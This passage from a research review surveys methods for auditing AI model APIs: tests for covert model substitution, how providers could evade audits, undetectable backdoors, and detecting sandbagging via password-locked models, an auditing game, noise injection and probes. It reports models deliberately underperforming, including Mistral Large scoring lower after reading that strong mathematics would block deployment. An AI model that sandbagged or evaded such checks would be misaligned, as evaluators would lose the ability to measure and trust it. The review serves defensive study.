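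$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

The denominator, computed from the variances $\sigma_t^2$, puts all answers on the same scale. A $z$ of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than a typical one.

All these quantities depend on the temperature $T$, which the provider may not have disclosed. The tester therefore tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This absorbs any shift that affects all the answers. She then counts the answers that still have a $z$ above 3.

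To set the threshold for this count, the auditor generates answers with the genuine model under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use, including various temperatures, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and lower-precision weights. For each configuration, she finds the count that only 5% of simulated audits of an honest provider would exceed, and she uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

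Mei and colleagues collected answers from 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The researchers could not confirm that the endpoints were honest, and classified them using the providers' documentation and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. The test's highest false-alarm rate at any of these endpoints was 6.9%. Without the allowance for repetition penalties, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers, apparently because the developer applies such a penalty.

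To measure the test's power, researchers mixed answers from six cheaper or older models into genuine ones. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, 200 requests gave at least 69% power in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. But when the substitute was the previous version of Qwen, served from the developer's platform with default settings and long answers, power never rose above 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. The previous version of a model is a natural choice of substitute for a provider that wants to cheat.

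After Mei and colleagues recalibrated the other two tests to tolerate the same honest configurations, both had zero power against substitution in one request out of ten. The researchers had to adapt the tests, and they gave Model Equality Testing only two answers per prompt in the main comparison. But it also detected nothing in a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt. Most of the loss of power seems to come from the tolerance, since many dishonest providers will also pass a threshold high enough for every honest one to pass.

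API-TAIL has a similar weakness with alterations other than substitution. Endpoints with weights quantised to 4 bits nearly always passed on short answers. One endpoint that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, which is encouraging but only one case. The experiments did not include fine-tuned or steered models. A steering vector that shifted every answer slightly could look the same as an unusual temperature setting from an honest provider, and the test would then adjust for it.

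### Closed models and the missing reference

All three tests need a trusted reference copy of the model. For an open-weight model, the researcher can download one from the developer. If she then tests a commercial service through an ordinary customer account and the service fails, she can infer that its weights or settings differ from hers. For a closed model, only the developer has a genuine copy, so she would have to rely on the party she wants to check.

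The developer's API can still serve as a reference for checking other companies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing to check shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. The paper cautions that passing the test does not certify a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts it used. The test also would not reveal a change OpenAI had made to its own API, because an honest reseller that passed requests straight to OpenAI would still match it.

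Without an independent reference, researchers can still compare the service with itself, either on different dates or from different accounts.

### Comparing dates

To test whether a service has changed over time, researchers can use its earlier answers in place of a reference model. The null hypothesis is that the service has not changed since those answers were collected. This suits researchers who rely on a provider's promise that a named snapshot will stay the same, and Gao and colleagues designed their test to allow such comparisons. But a researcher who wants to know when a change happened has to repeat the test often, and collecting hundreds of long answers each time becomes expensive.

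Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method for services that return log-probabilities. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens, of which most services return between 5 and 20. These fluctuate slightly for the reasons that make honest providers differ, so the researchers sent the request ten times in each period and averaged the value for each token. They then took the average gap between the two periods:

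$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of different tokens that appeared, and $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the first and second periods. They got a p-value by shuffling the readings between the two periods, much as Kröger and Barkett did with a chatbot's answers.

One letter is enough because most changes to a model affect nearly all its weights, which slightly shifts the scores for every prompt. The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small models by fine-tuning them, training adapters, deleting weights or adding random noise. They then measured how well each method separated altered from unaltered models, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.92 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.67. Log-probability tracking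 could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. At GPT-4.1's prices, running it every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

All the methods the researchers compared had trouble detecting adapters. After 256 training steps on the smallest Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning had moved the weights about 250 times as far as an adapter had. An adapter can change the weights only in a limited number of directions, so the same training usually produces a smaller change. These adapters were trained very lightly, and one trained enough to change a model's behaviour noticeably would probably be easier to detect. The researchers did not test hidden prompts, though they expected the method to detect them.

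They also followed 189 real endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or just under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They counted a change only when the gap rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, which is a very high threshold. But they had no independent record of real changes, so nobody can calculate how many they missed or wrongly reported. They asked some providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

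Few services return the log-probabilities this method needs. When the researchers checked OpenRouter, 23% of working endpoints returned them. Anthropic's API did not in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues. A provider can also obstruct the test while still returning log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes each reading more expensive.

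A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), gets much of the same sensitivity from text alone. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an alteration raises one by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to detect. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to 73%. If the tokens are not close to a tie, a low temperature makes the change harder to detect, because the same token wins before and after it.

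Researchers can find border inputs, which produce more than one answer even at the lowest temperature, without knowing anything about the model. They send random inputs three times each at that temperature and keep those whose answers vary. On most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. To check for changes later, they only need to resend those inputs and see whether the answers still split the same way. On altered models, the method performed about as well as log-probability tracking and cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. The researchers also tried it on 131 live endpoints.

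Such monitoring can uncover faults as well as deliberate changes. The same paper cites bugs that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. They went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

The experiments behind these tests covered different alterations, so good results on one kind should not be carried over to another:

| Test | What the researcher needs | API requests per check | Alterations tried |
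|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a genuine copy or earlier answers | 250 | Quantisation, watermarks, full fine-tuning, other models |
| Rank-Based Uniformity Test | Text and a genuine copy | 100 | Quantisation, hidden jailbreak prompts, adapters, other models, sampling settings |
| API-TAIL | Text and a genuine copy | 200 | Other models mixed in; a few live endpoints with quantised weights or an added prompt |
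| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities and earlier readings | 10 on each date | Full fine-tuning, adapters, deleted weights, random noise |
| Border inputs | Text and earlier answers | Up to about 1,500 to set up, then far fewer | The same kinds as for log-probability tracking |

Steering vectors, which Anthropic named as one of its methods for Fable 5, are missing from the last column.

### Comparing accounts

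Comparing an API's outputs from different dates cannot reveal an alteration that was there from the first day, or one that affects only other people's accounts. To detect the second kind, two researchers can send the same prompts from different accounts and test whether the answers come from the same distribution. The published experiments compared services and dates, not accounts, but the same mathematics applies. Model Equality Testing, log-probability tracking and border inputs would all work, because none of them requires the model's weights.

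Neither account has a known honest rate, so the researchers have to estimate both. In the earlier example, where one model says "yes" half the time and the other 60% of the time, they would need about 387 samples from each account instead of 194 in total. They should send the requests from both accounts over the same period and in mixed order. If they ran one account's prompts on a quiet Sunday and the other's on a busy Monday, differences in batching could look like special treatment. A third account at one of the institutions would also help, because the gap between two accounts that should be alike shows how much variation is normal.

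If the accounts differ by clearly more than that, the provider is not giving every user the same model and settings. The cause could still be innocent, such as data centres with different chips or a trial of a new version on randomly chosen customers. Repeating the test with several accounts of each kind would help rule these out, because random assignment or location would be unlikely to give every known evaluator one distribution and every anonymous customer another.

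Matching results from two accounts prove less than differing results, since both accounts could be on the provider's list of researchers. A benchmark operator therefore learns more from an account that the provider cannot connect with any research group, if the terms of service allow one.

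## What tests through an API cannot detect

Researchers usually measure a test's power against an altered model that behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. A real provider may expect tests and change what it serves in response, which can defeat a test that works well against a provider that doesn't adapt.

In the earlier formula for conditional modification, $q(x)$ is the chance that a provider alters request $x$. If the provider recognises every request in a test and sets $q(x)$ to zero for those requests, the tester receives answers only from the genuine model. Her test then raises the alarm exactly as often as it would with an honest provider. If she set the false-alarm rate at 5%, the power is also 5%, however many requests she sends.

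A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the unaltered model. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider can use prompt caching, in which a server saves its work on text it has already processed, to spot tests that rely on unusual sets of prompts. The rank test avoids this by sending ordinary questions once each. A provider that used the unaltered model for all such requests would also be using it for ordinary customers, and would lose most of what it hoped to gain from the alteration. But the provider can still evade the rank test if it recognises the researcher's account.

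### Four ways to weaken a test

Cai and colleagues studied how tests hold up when a provider compresses the model, substitutes another at random, recognises benchmark questions or withholds information.

A provider can compress a model without knowing how researchers will test it, and the test can still miss the change. Model Equality Testing usually missed 8-bit quantisation, a form of compression, in the smaller models because the compressed and genuine versions produce very similar text.

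Random substitution weakens the test further, and a short calculation shows how fast. Let $P$ be the genuine model, $A$ the substitute and $Q$ the service, which uses the substitute for a share $q$ of requests. For the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure of distance in Model Equality Testing,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = q^2 \, \mathrm{MMD}(P, A)$$

If the substitute answers a fifth of the requests, the distance shrinks to a twenty-fifth, so an MMD of 4 would become 0.16, while the sampling noise stays about the same. This helps explain why, when Cai and colleagues had a larger quantised model answer a fifth of the requests, the test detected it no more often than it raised false alarms.

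A benchmark test can fail completely if the provider recognises its questions. Anyone can download a public benchmark, so a provider could send those questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. The score would then be accurate for the genuine model but would not measure the one customers use.

A provider can also return only text, which rules out log-probability tracking. Tests that use border inputs recover much of that method's sensitivity without log-probabilities.

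Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. Zhu and colleagues, drawing on work by Cai and colleagues, note that such questions don't distinguish between model sizes, versions or levels of compression. Fingerprinting methods, which identify a model from patterns in its writing, are designed to recognise it even after fine-tuning, so they tend to miss the changes an auditor is looking for.

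Cai and colleagues conclude that software-only methods are "fundamentally unreliable" and recommend secure hardware instead. They also say that ordinary variation between runs defeats checks based on log-probabilities. This is true of checks that require an exact match with a local copy, but log-probability tracking reduces the effect of the variation by averaging repeated readings. Software tests can still catch crude changes, such as replacing the model with a very different one, so the conclusion applies better to small changes and to providers that can tell when someone is testing them.

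### How many requests a rare change takes

Anthropic estimated that its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Suppose a provider altered that share of requests entirely at random. The chance that a researcher meets at least one altered answer in $n$ requests is $1 - (1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance, she needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

With $q = 0.0003$, that comes to 9,985 requests. About three of the answers would be altered, with nothing to mark them. She could find them by reading if the alteration produced gibberish, but slightly worse code would look like the model's ordinary mistakes.

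She could instead look for a shift in the average, as in the earlier example where the genuine model answers "yes" half the time and the altered one 60% of the time. As before, cutting the altered share to a tenth means she needs about a hundred times as many requests. For 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, the figures are:

| Share of her requests altered | Requests for a 95% chance of meeting one | Requests to detect the shift in the average |
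|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 9,985 | About 2.2 billion |
| 1% | 299 | About 2 million |
| 30% | 9 | About 2,200 |
| 100% | 1 | 194 |

However, Anthropic's limits targeted work on frontier language models, and by the earlier estimate they could have affected 30% or more of the requests from some organisations. A researcher doing similar work would probably get an altered answer within nine requests. She would also need only one-millionth as many requests to detect the shift as someone sampling all traffic at random.

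A researcher gains far more by asking about the right subject than by asking more questions. If the provider alters every answer on one subject, she has a good chance of detecting it with 194 questions about that subject, but almost none if she spreads them over everything people ask a chatbot.

She also has to know which subject to test. Anthropic named it in the system card, but a more secretive provider would not. If she tested 500 possible subjects, each at the usual 5% threshold, she would get about 25 false alarms from an honest provider. To keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, she needs a threshold of 0.01% for each subject. That raises the number of requests per subject from 194 to about 555, or nearly 280,000 for the whole survey. With a closed model, she would also have to estimate the honest rate from another account or an earlier date, which takes even more requests.

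### An experiment on the choice of questions

*Trust from afar* (2026) tested the same idea on GPT-2, a small language model whose weights OpenAI released in 2019. The tester sends prompts, called challenges, to a remote model and compares its responses with those of a trusted copy. The experiments covered fine-tuned and compressed versions of GPT-2, an adaptive version that switched between models, and one with a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

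The number of queries the tester needed depended mainly on the kind of challenge, and less on how the model had been altered. The adaptive version passed challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. The backdoored version passed every ordinary set of challenges, however many queries the tester sent, but failed the first query designed with the trigger in mind.

The count of one excludes the work of finding the trigger, which could be nearly all of the work for a real provider's model. The mixed challenge succeeded against a version prepared for something else, and a provider that had studied mixed challenges could prepare for them too. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out that a provider is switching models during an audit. It proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each response to a particular model.

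The exact counts probably don't carry over to frontier models, which write much longer answers under hidden system prompts and changing server conditions. Outsiders also have no trusted copy of a closed model to compare with. The main finding, that a test will miss any alteration its questions never trigger, should carry over better because it does not depend on a model's size.

### Backdoors that nobody can find without a key

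*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some backdoors, a tester has no realistic chance of finding an unknown trigger by trying inputs. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model with a backdoor in it. The company can then sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's model approves the loan.

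Formally, the classifier $\tilde{h}$ gives each input $x$ the answer 1 or −1. The company holds a secret key that lets it turn any $x$ into a very similar input $x'$ with the opposite answer:

$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$$

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier $\tilde{h}$ from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

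If a model misbehaves only when its input contains a password of 20 random letters, a tester who tried a trillion passwords a second would need about 600 million years to try them all. But anyone who read the model's code might find the password, and anyone who saw it once could reuse it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore used a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. Their backdoored classifier treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. A checking routine sets the answer if the signature is valid, and otherwise the original classifier does.

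For an observer with black-box access, the result covers every training procedure for classifiers and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. This remains true if the observer can read the weights, though she might then notice the checking routine, which this construction does not hide.

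Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for an observer with white-box access, but only for two simple kinds of network. Both have a single hidden layer with random weights, which the company draws from a distribution that contains a secret pattern but looks random to anyone without the key. Detecting the pattern without the key would require solving problems that cryptographers or computer scientists believe to be intractable. Because the company can follow the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers, a client who checked everything else would find nothing wrong.

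This second result does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights of a modern language model, which has many layers whose weights are adjusted over a very large number of training steps. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. They showed that signature backdoors can survive further training, but leave open whether a backdoor of this second kind could. The theorems also do not cover the backdoors that people have so far put into language models by fine-tuning, which may be much easier to find.

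The theorems also have little bearing on limits like those in Fable 5. A keyed backdoor stays hidden because only someone with the key can write an input that triggers it. A limit on AI research has to respond to requests that ordinary engineers write, so a researcher can write them too. The theorems matter more for an evaluator who wants to establish that a model has no hidden behaviour at all, because she cannot do so through an API with any feasible number of queries. The provider could also leave the weights unchanged and have its software check each request for a secret code before the request reached the model.

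It may be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. If the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, the trigger stops working. The defender has to know roughly how large that change is, and too much noise makes the answers to ordinary inputs unreliable. The method suits numerical inputs but is harder to apply to language, because replacing random words can change the question.

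### Whether deeper access can replace more queries

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far an auditor can trade one resource for another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each kind, they varied the probe's size, its access to the model and the number of queries it was trained on.

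In a task close to covert modification, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the probe could detect when a developer had reported a model's answer to a different input instead of its real answer to the query. They trained 1,500 small classifiers to serve as the audited models. To make the false answers plausible, they took each one from a similar input to which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

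With only the yes-or-no answer, the probe did no better than guessing, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. More queries and larger probes made no difference. Access to the numerical score behind the answer raised the result by 0.08 on average, and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, perhaps because it retained details of the input that later layers had lost. With access to the model's internals, extra queries improved the probe's result up to about 100 per model.

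The probe failed completely when given only answers, partly because of how the experiment was designed. It evaluated one answer at a time, from models that were new to it, and had no reference copy. With a copy, it could have run the same query on it and compared the answers. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that collecting more plausible answers does not produce evidence of tampering if each answer alone contains none. This conclusion still applies to most closed models.

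The second task used four openly available language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. In the training examples, a user asked whether a statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt, and classified whether the reply was a lie. Extra queries did help on this task. For probes without access to hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the score by about 0.17, but only to 0.90 on average. Probes with access to one hidden layer scored 0.92 with just 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

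Deeper layers added little after the first, so an auditor would not have needed full white-box access. The exception was Mistral's model, where deeper layers kept adding information and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have detected the instruction to lie. If so, the probes could help someone find a hidden prompt but would not be a general lie detector. On kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most transcripts. For some kinds of lie, deeper access made the results worse.

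In the third task, the probe estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Access to the internals reduced its error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. The difference in treatment is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can calculate it from the outputs alone. A researcher measuring political bias in a chatbot is in much the same position, provided the chatbot is the one other people use.

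All these experiments also relied on the assumption that the internal numbers came from a real run of the audited model. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than a single answer, which seems right if the developer has to invent them. But a developer can keep the genuine model running for auditors and send them its real activations while giving customers a different model.

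## Finding models altered to underperform

Changes that make a model fail tests of dangerous capabilities matter most for safety evaluation, because a low score can lead a developer to release the model with too few safeguards. Researchers look for such changes by trying to bring out the hidden ability or by looking for signs of it inside the model.

### METR's guidelines

In its 2024 guidelines on measuring model capabilities, METR warned that someone might tweak a model to fail an evaluator's particular tasks while keeping most of the relevant abilities. Its remedy was elicitation, an active effort to get the best performance out of a model. To cheat, a developer would then need a model that still failed after evaluators had trained it and given it better tools.

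METR advised evaluators to fine-tune the model at least to follow instructions, use tools and work on its own. They should practise on one set of tasks, run a separate test set, and explain every result that fell short of the best possible. If a failure is spurious, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, they should fix it or count the task as a success. If a failure has no obvious fix, such as misunderstanding a difficult technical concept, they should try to train it away on the practice tasks, but still count it as a failure if it appears in the test. METR also suggested checking whether success falls smoothly as tasks get harder. If a model does badly even on easy tasks, the evaluators may have failed to bring out its full ability.

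A careful developer could exploit this sorting by training a model to make the same mistakes as a weaker model. According to METR, an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to recognise a spurious failure caused by the model's habits, but these mistakes would look like real limits, and evaluators would leave many of them in the score. METR described its advice as "informed and reasoned guesses" because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way. It suggested trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which has an ability that researchers have hidden on purpose, to see whether the lock changed the final score.

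### Password-locked models and fine-tuning

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such models to test elicitation methods against a known answer. They trained a model on two kinds of example:

$$D = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is a weaker model's answer and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a good answer. In the coding experiment, a model with seven billion weights learned to imitate one with a billion. The larger model wrote poor code unless the prompt contained the password, so someone who didn't know the password would underestimate its ability. Greenblatt and colleagues compared the risk to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' high emissions.

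In the same year, van der Weij and colleagues formally defined sandbagging for AI evaluations. They showed that prompts or fine-tuning could make models underperform on chosen tests while maintaining their general performance, according to Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning could unlock a password-locked model without the password. On tasks that need a long answer, such as coding, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even those with different passwords. A small amount of training is enough because the model already has the ability and only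 has to learn to use it without the password.

The examples have to be good, however. Training on answers from a mediocre model recovered less of the hidden performance, no matter how many the researchers used. If nobody can write a correct answer but someone can recognise one, evaluators can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the researchers had the locked model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This worked well for coding but poorly for mathematics, where the locked model gave too few correct answers to learn from. An evaluator could face the same difficulty with a dangerous task that no human expert can do.

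Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to simulate a developer who actively resists elicitation, for example by designing a model to thwart fine-tuning. In a small experiment on simple functions, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later.

### The auditing game

UK AISI, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested detection under more hostile conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to work out which ones were underperforming and on what tests. Each team had three or four people.

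A model counted as underperforming if it scored at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given its password. The harmless models had to score within 5 points of the originals, but the red team could give them odd behaviors to make them look suspicious. The blue team had the weights, could see every prompt, and had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that it knew to be harmless. The rules barred the blue team from working out which public models the five models came from, because a comparison with the originals would have exposed any drop in performance.

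In a trial game where the red team made little effort to deceive, the blue team caught one of two underperforming models by reading its answers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three harmless ones. The red team had trained the detected model on answers written under instructions to make mistakes. Some of its errors were plainly deliberate, such as multiplying a value by 10 for no reason.

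For the final game, the red team trained its two underperforming models to imitate Llama-3.1-8B instead. The table gives the blue team's stated confidence that each model was underperforming:

| Model | What the red team did | Underperforms? | Confidence, phase one | Confidence, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Trained a 70-billion-weight Llama to imitate the small one on most tasks | Yes | 25% | 96% |
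| Oak | Trained the same large Llama to imitate the small one on hacking tasks, and to overuse double negatives | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Trained a harmless model to overuse double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Trained a harmless model to switch languages now and then | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Padded the small Llama with layers that do nothing | No | 95% | 95% |

In phase one, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading answers, trying different prompts and examining activations, but could not train the models. It got only Oak right, and was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because the rules counted a model as caught only if the team reported at least 90% confidence.

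Cedar's answers gave the blue team no clue that the model had been altered. One question asked how many musical instruments were in a list of objects. Cedar gave the correct answer, 11, with its password. Without the password it answered 8, after the same sort of muddled counting that led the small Llama to answer 6. The harmless models looked more suspicious. An AI tool that compared answers flagged Baobab partly because its 49.9% score was so close to half. The blue team also expected Yew to do better than the small Llama because Yew appeared to be larger.

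Prompting also misled the blue team. The team had hoped that the right instructions would raise an underperforming model's score much more than a harmless one's, but harmless models often improved as much as Cedar did, or more. Some improved even with irrelevant prompts. The one success was a prompt that raised Oak's score on the hacking test by eight points.

In phase two, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each kind of task it tried, it trained the model repeatedly on a single correct answer from a stronger Claude model. Cedar improved so much across several tests that the team correctly changed its verdict. The team also cleared Maple, but it wrongly cleared Oak, and it ran out of time to train Yew at all or to train any model on the hacking tasks. It finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

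Later experiments showed that fine-tuning on one example would have raised Oak's score on the hacking test by about 35 points. The password raised it by only 13, so the gain from fine-tuning can greatly overstate how much a model was underperforming.

Harmless models can improve too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the small Llama gained 10 on one group of reasoning tasks. Most of the models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe after one example, because the opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

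Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing underperformance than at proving it. To estimate how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator can train it and report the higher score, whatever caused the lower one. But accusing the developer of cheating would require the evaluator to show that an unaltered model would not have improved as much. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the kind of task being tested before measuring dangerous capabilities.

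The training has to match the task. Training on one science example raised Cedar's hacking score by 17 points because Cedar underperformed on nearly everything, but training on examples from other subjects had no effect on Oak's. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either, though it had worked in earlier studies by other groups.

These results come from one blue team and ten models across both games, so they cannot give a reliable detection rate. The tests all had clear right answers, and the four underperforming models were all built from the same large Llama model. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that training a model directly to underperform simulates a malicious developer better than it simulates a model that develops the behaviour by itself. A real developer would have more freedom than the red team, since the rules barred the team from training its models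 to evade methods that examine their internals.

### Signs in the answers

Some methods based on text may still work despite Cedar's success. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use to catch people who fake memory problems. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing should get about 25% right. Someone who gets only 10 out of 100 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them, because guessing would produce a score that low about once in 7,000 tests.

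Small models that researchers told to underperform favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E 32% of the time and option F 26%. Such a pattern could help identify a model instructed to fail. It would be less useful for detecting a model like Cedar, whose training rewards it for spreading its answers as a genuinely weaker model would.

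Evaluators can also change how a test is presented without changing its questions. In one experiment in *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave a model harmless questions either on their own or under a note that presented them as a dangerous-capability evaluation. The model's instructions told it to underperform covertly on such evaluations. If scores fall only when the note is present, the note is triggering the drop. An outside researcher could run this test through an ordinary API, and it could expose a rule for underperforming in either the provider's software or the model's weights. It would miss a rule triggered by the researcher's account or the subject of the questions.

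### Adding noise to the weights

Random damage to a model should normally make it worse. Tice and colleagues reasoned that in an underperforming model, the damage might disrupt whatever causes the underperformance before it destroys the ability itself. They added a small random number $\epsilon$ to each weight:

$$P' = P + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They raised the noise level $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.01 in a hundred steps, did this with five different sets of random numbers, and tested the model each time. Then they divided the best score $m$ by the score without noise $b$:

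$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

If a model scored 30% without noise and at best 60% with it, $\phi$ would be 2. Even for a model working normally, $\phi$ can be slightly above 1 by chance, because $m$ is the highest of several hundred results. Average $\phi$ ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models working normally and from 1.18 to 10.3 for underperforming ones.

Most of the underperforming models had explicit instructions to fail, but Mistral Large's system prompt told it to do its best. The model then came across a developer's note saying that a model that did too well at mathematics would not be deployed. It answered 20 of 30 questions correctly, while two of the noisy versions answered all 30.

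The method was much weaker when Taylor and colleagues later tried a version of it on Cedar and Oak, models from the auditing game. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they were not, but it varied too much to distinguish the two reliably. Noise sometimes improved Cedar's performance even when it was given its password. The two password-locked models that Tice and colleagues tested had improved threefold and fivefold, so how well the method works depends heavily on how a developer builds the lock.

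Tice and colleagues also warn that noise may do more damage to the skills needed for harder tests, such as software engineering. Long tasks are also less practical to test this way, because the evaluator has to repeat them at many noise levels.

### Reading the activations

In the auditing game, the blue team trained probes on each model's activations to detect deception. It told the model to pretend to be honest or dishonest while it processed true and false statements. For an activation $h$, the probe calculates

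$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where training sets $w$ and $b$ so that $s$ is high in the dishonest cases. The team then averaged $s$ over each answer in the real tests.

Probes were probably the team's best method in phase one. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, and a later check showed that the scores fell when Cedar had its password. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. Double negatives triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Maple also looked deceptive until researchers compared it with a larger set of ordinary conversations. Oak's probe scores were no higher when it was underperforming than when it had its password.

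A dishonest developer could exploit the need for a baseline by making a model's activations look deceptive in ordinary conversations too, so that high readings on a dangerous-capability test would not stand out. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes behave differently in different models and struggle with unfamiliar kinds of deception, which fits the drop Goyal and colleagues found. Its own method intervenes on attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another, to recover the hidden ability.

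If researchers have an earlier version of the model, they can look for traces of what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference between the activations:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right]$$

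Here $x_i$ is a passage, $N$ is the number of passages and $j$ is the token's position. The researchers translated the differences into related words. They also added the differences to the fine-tuned model as steering vectors, which exaggerated what it had learned. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and the steered model answered an unrelated request with baking instructions.

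An AI agent received these activation results and sent up to five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, using up to 50 prompts.

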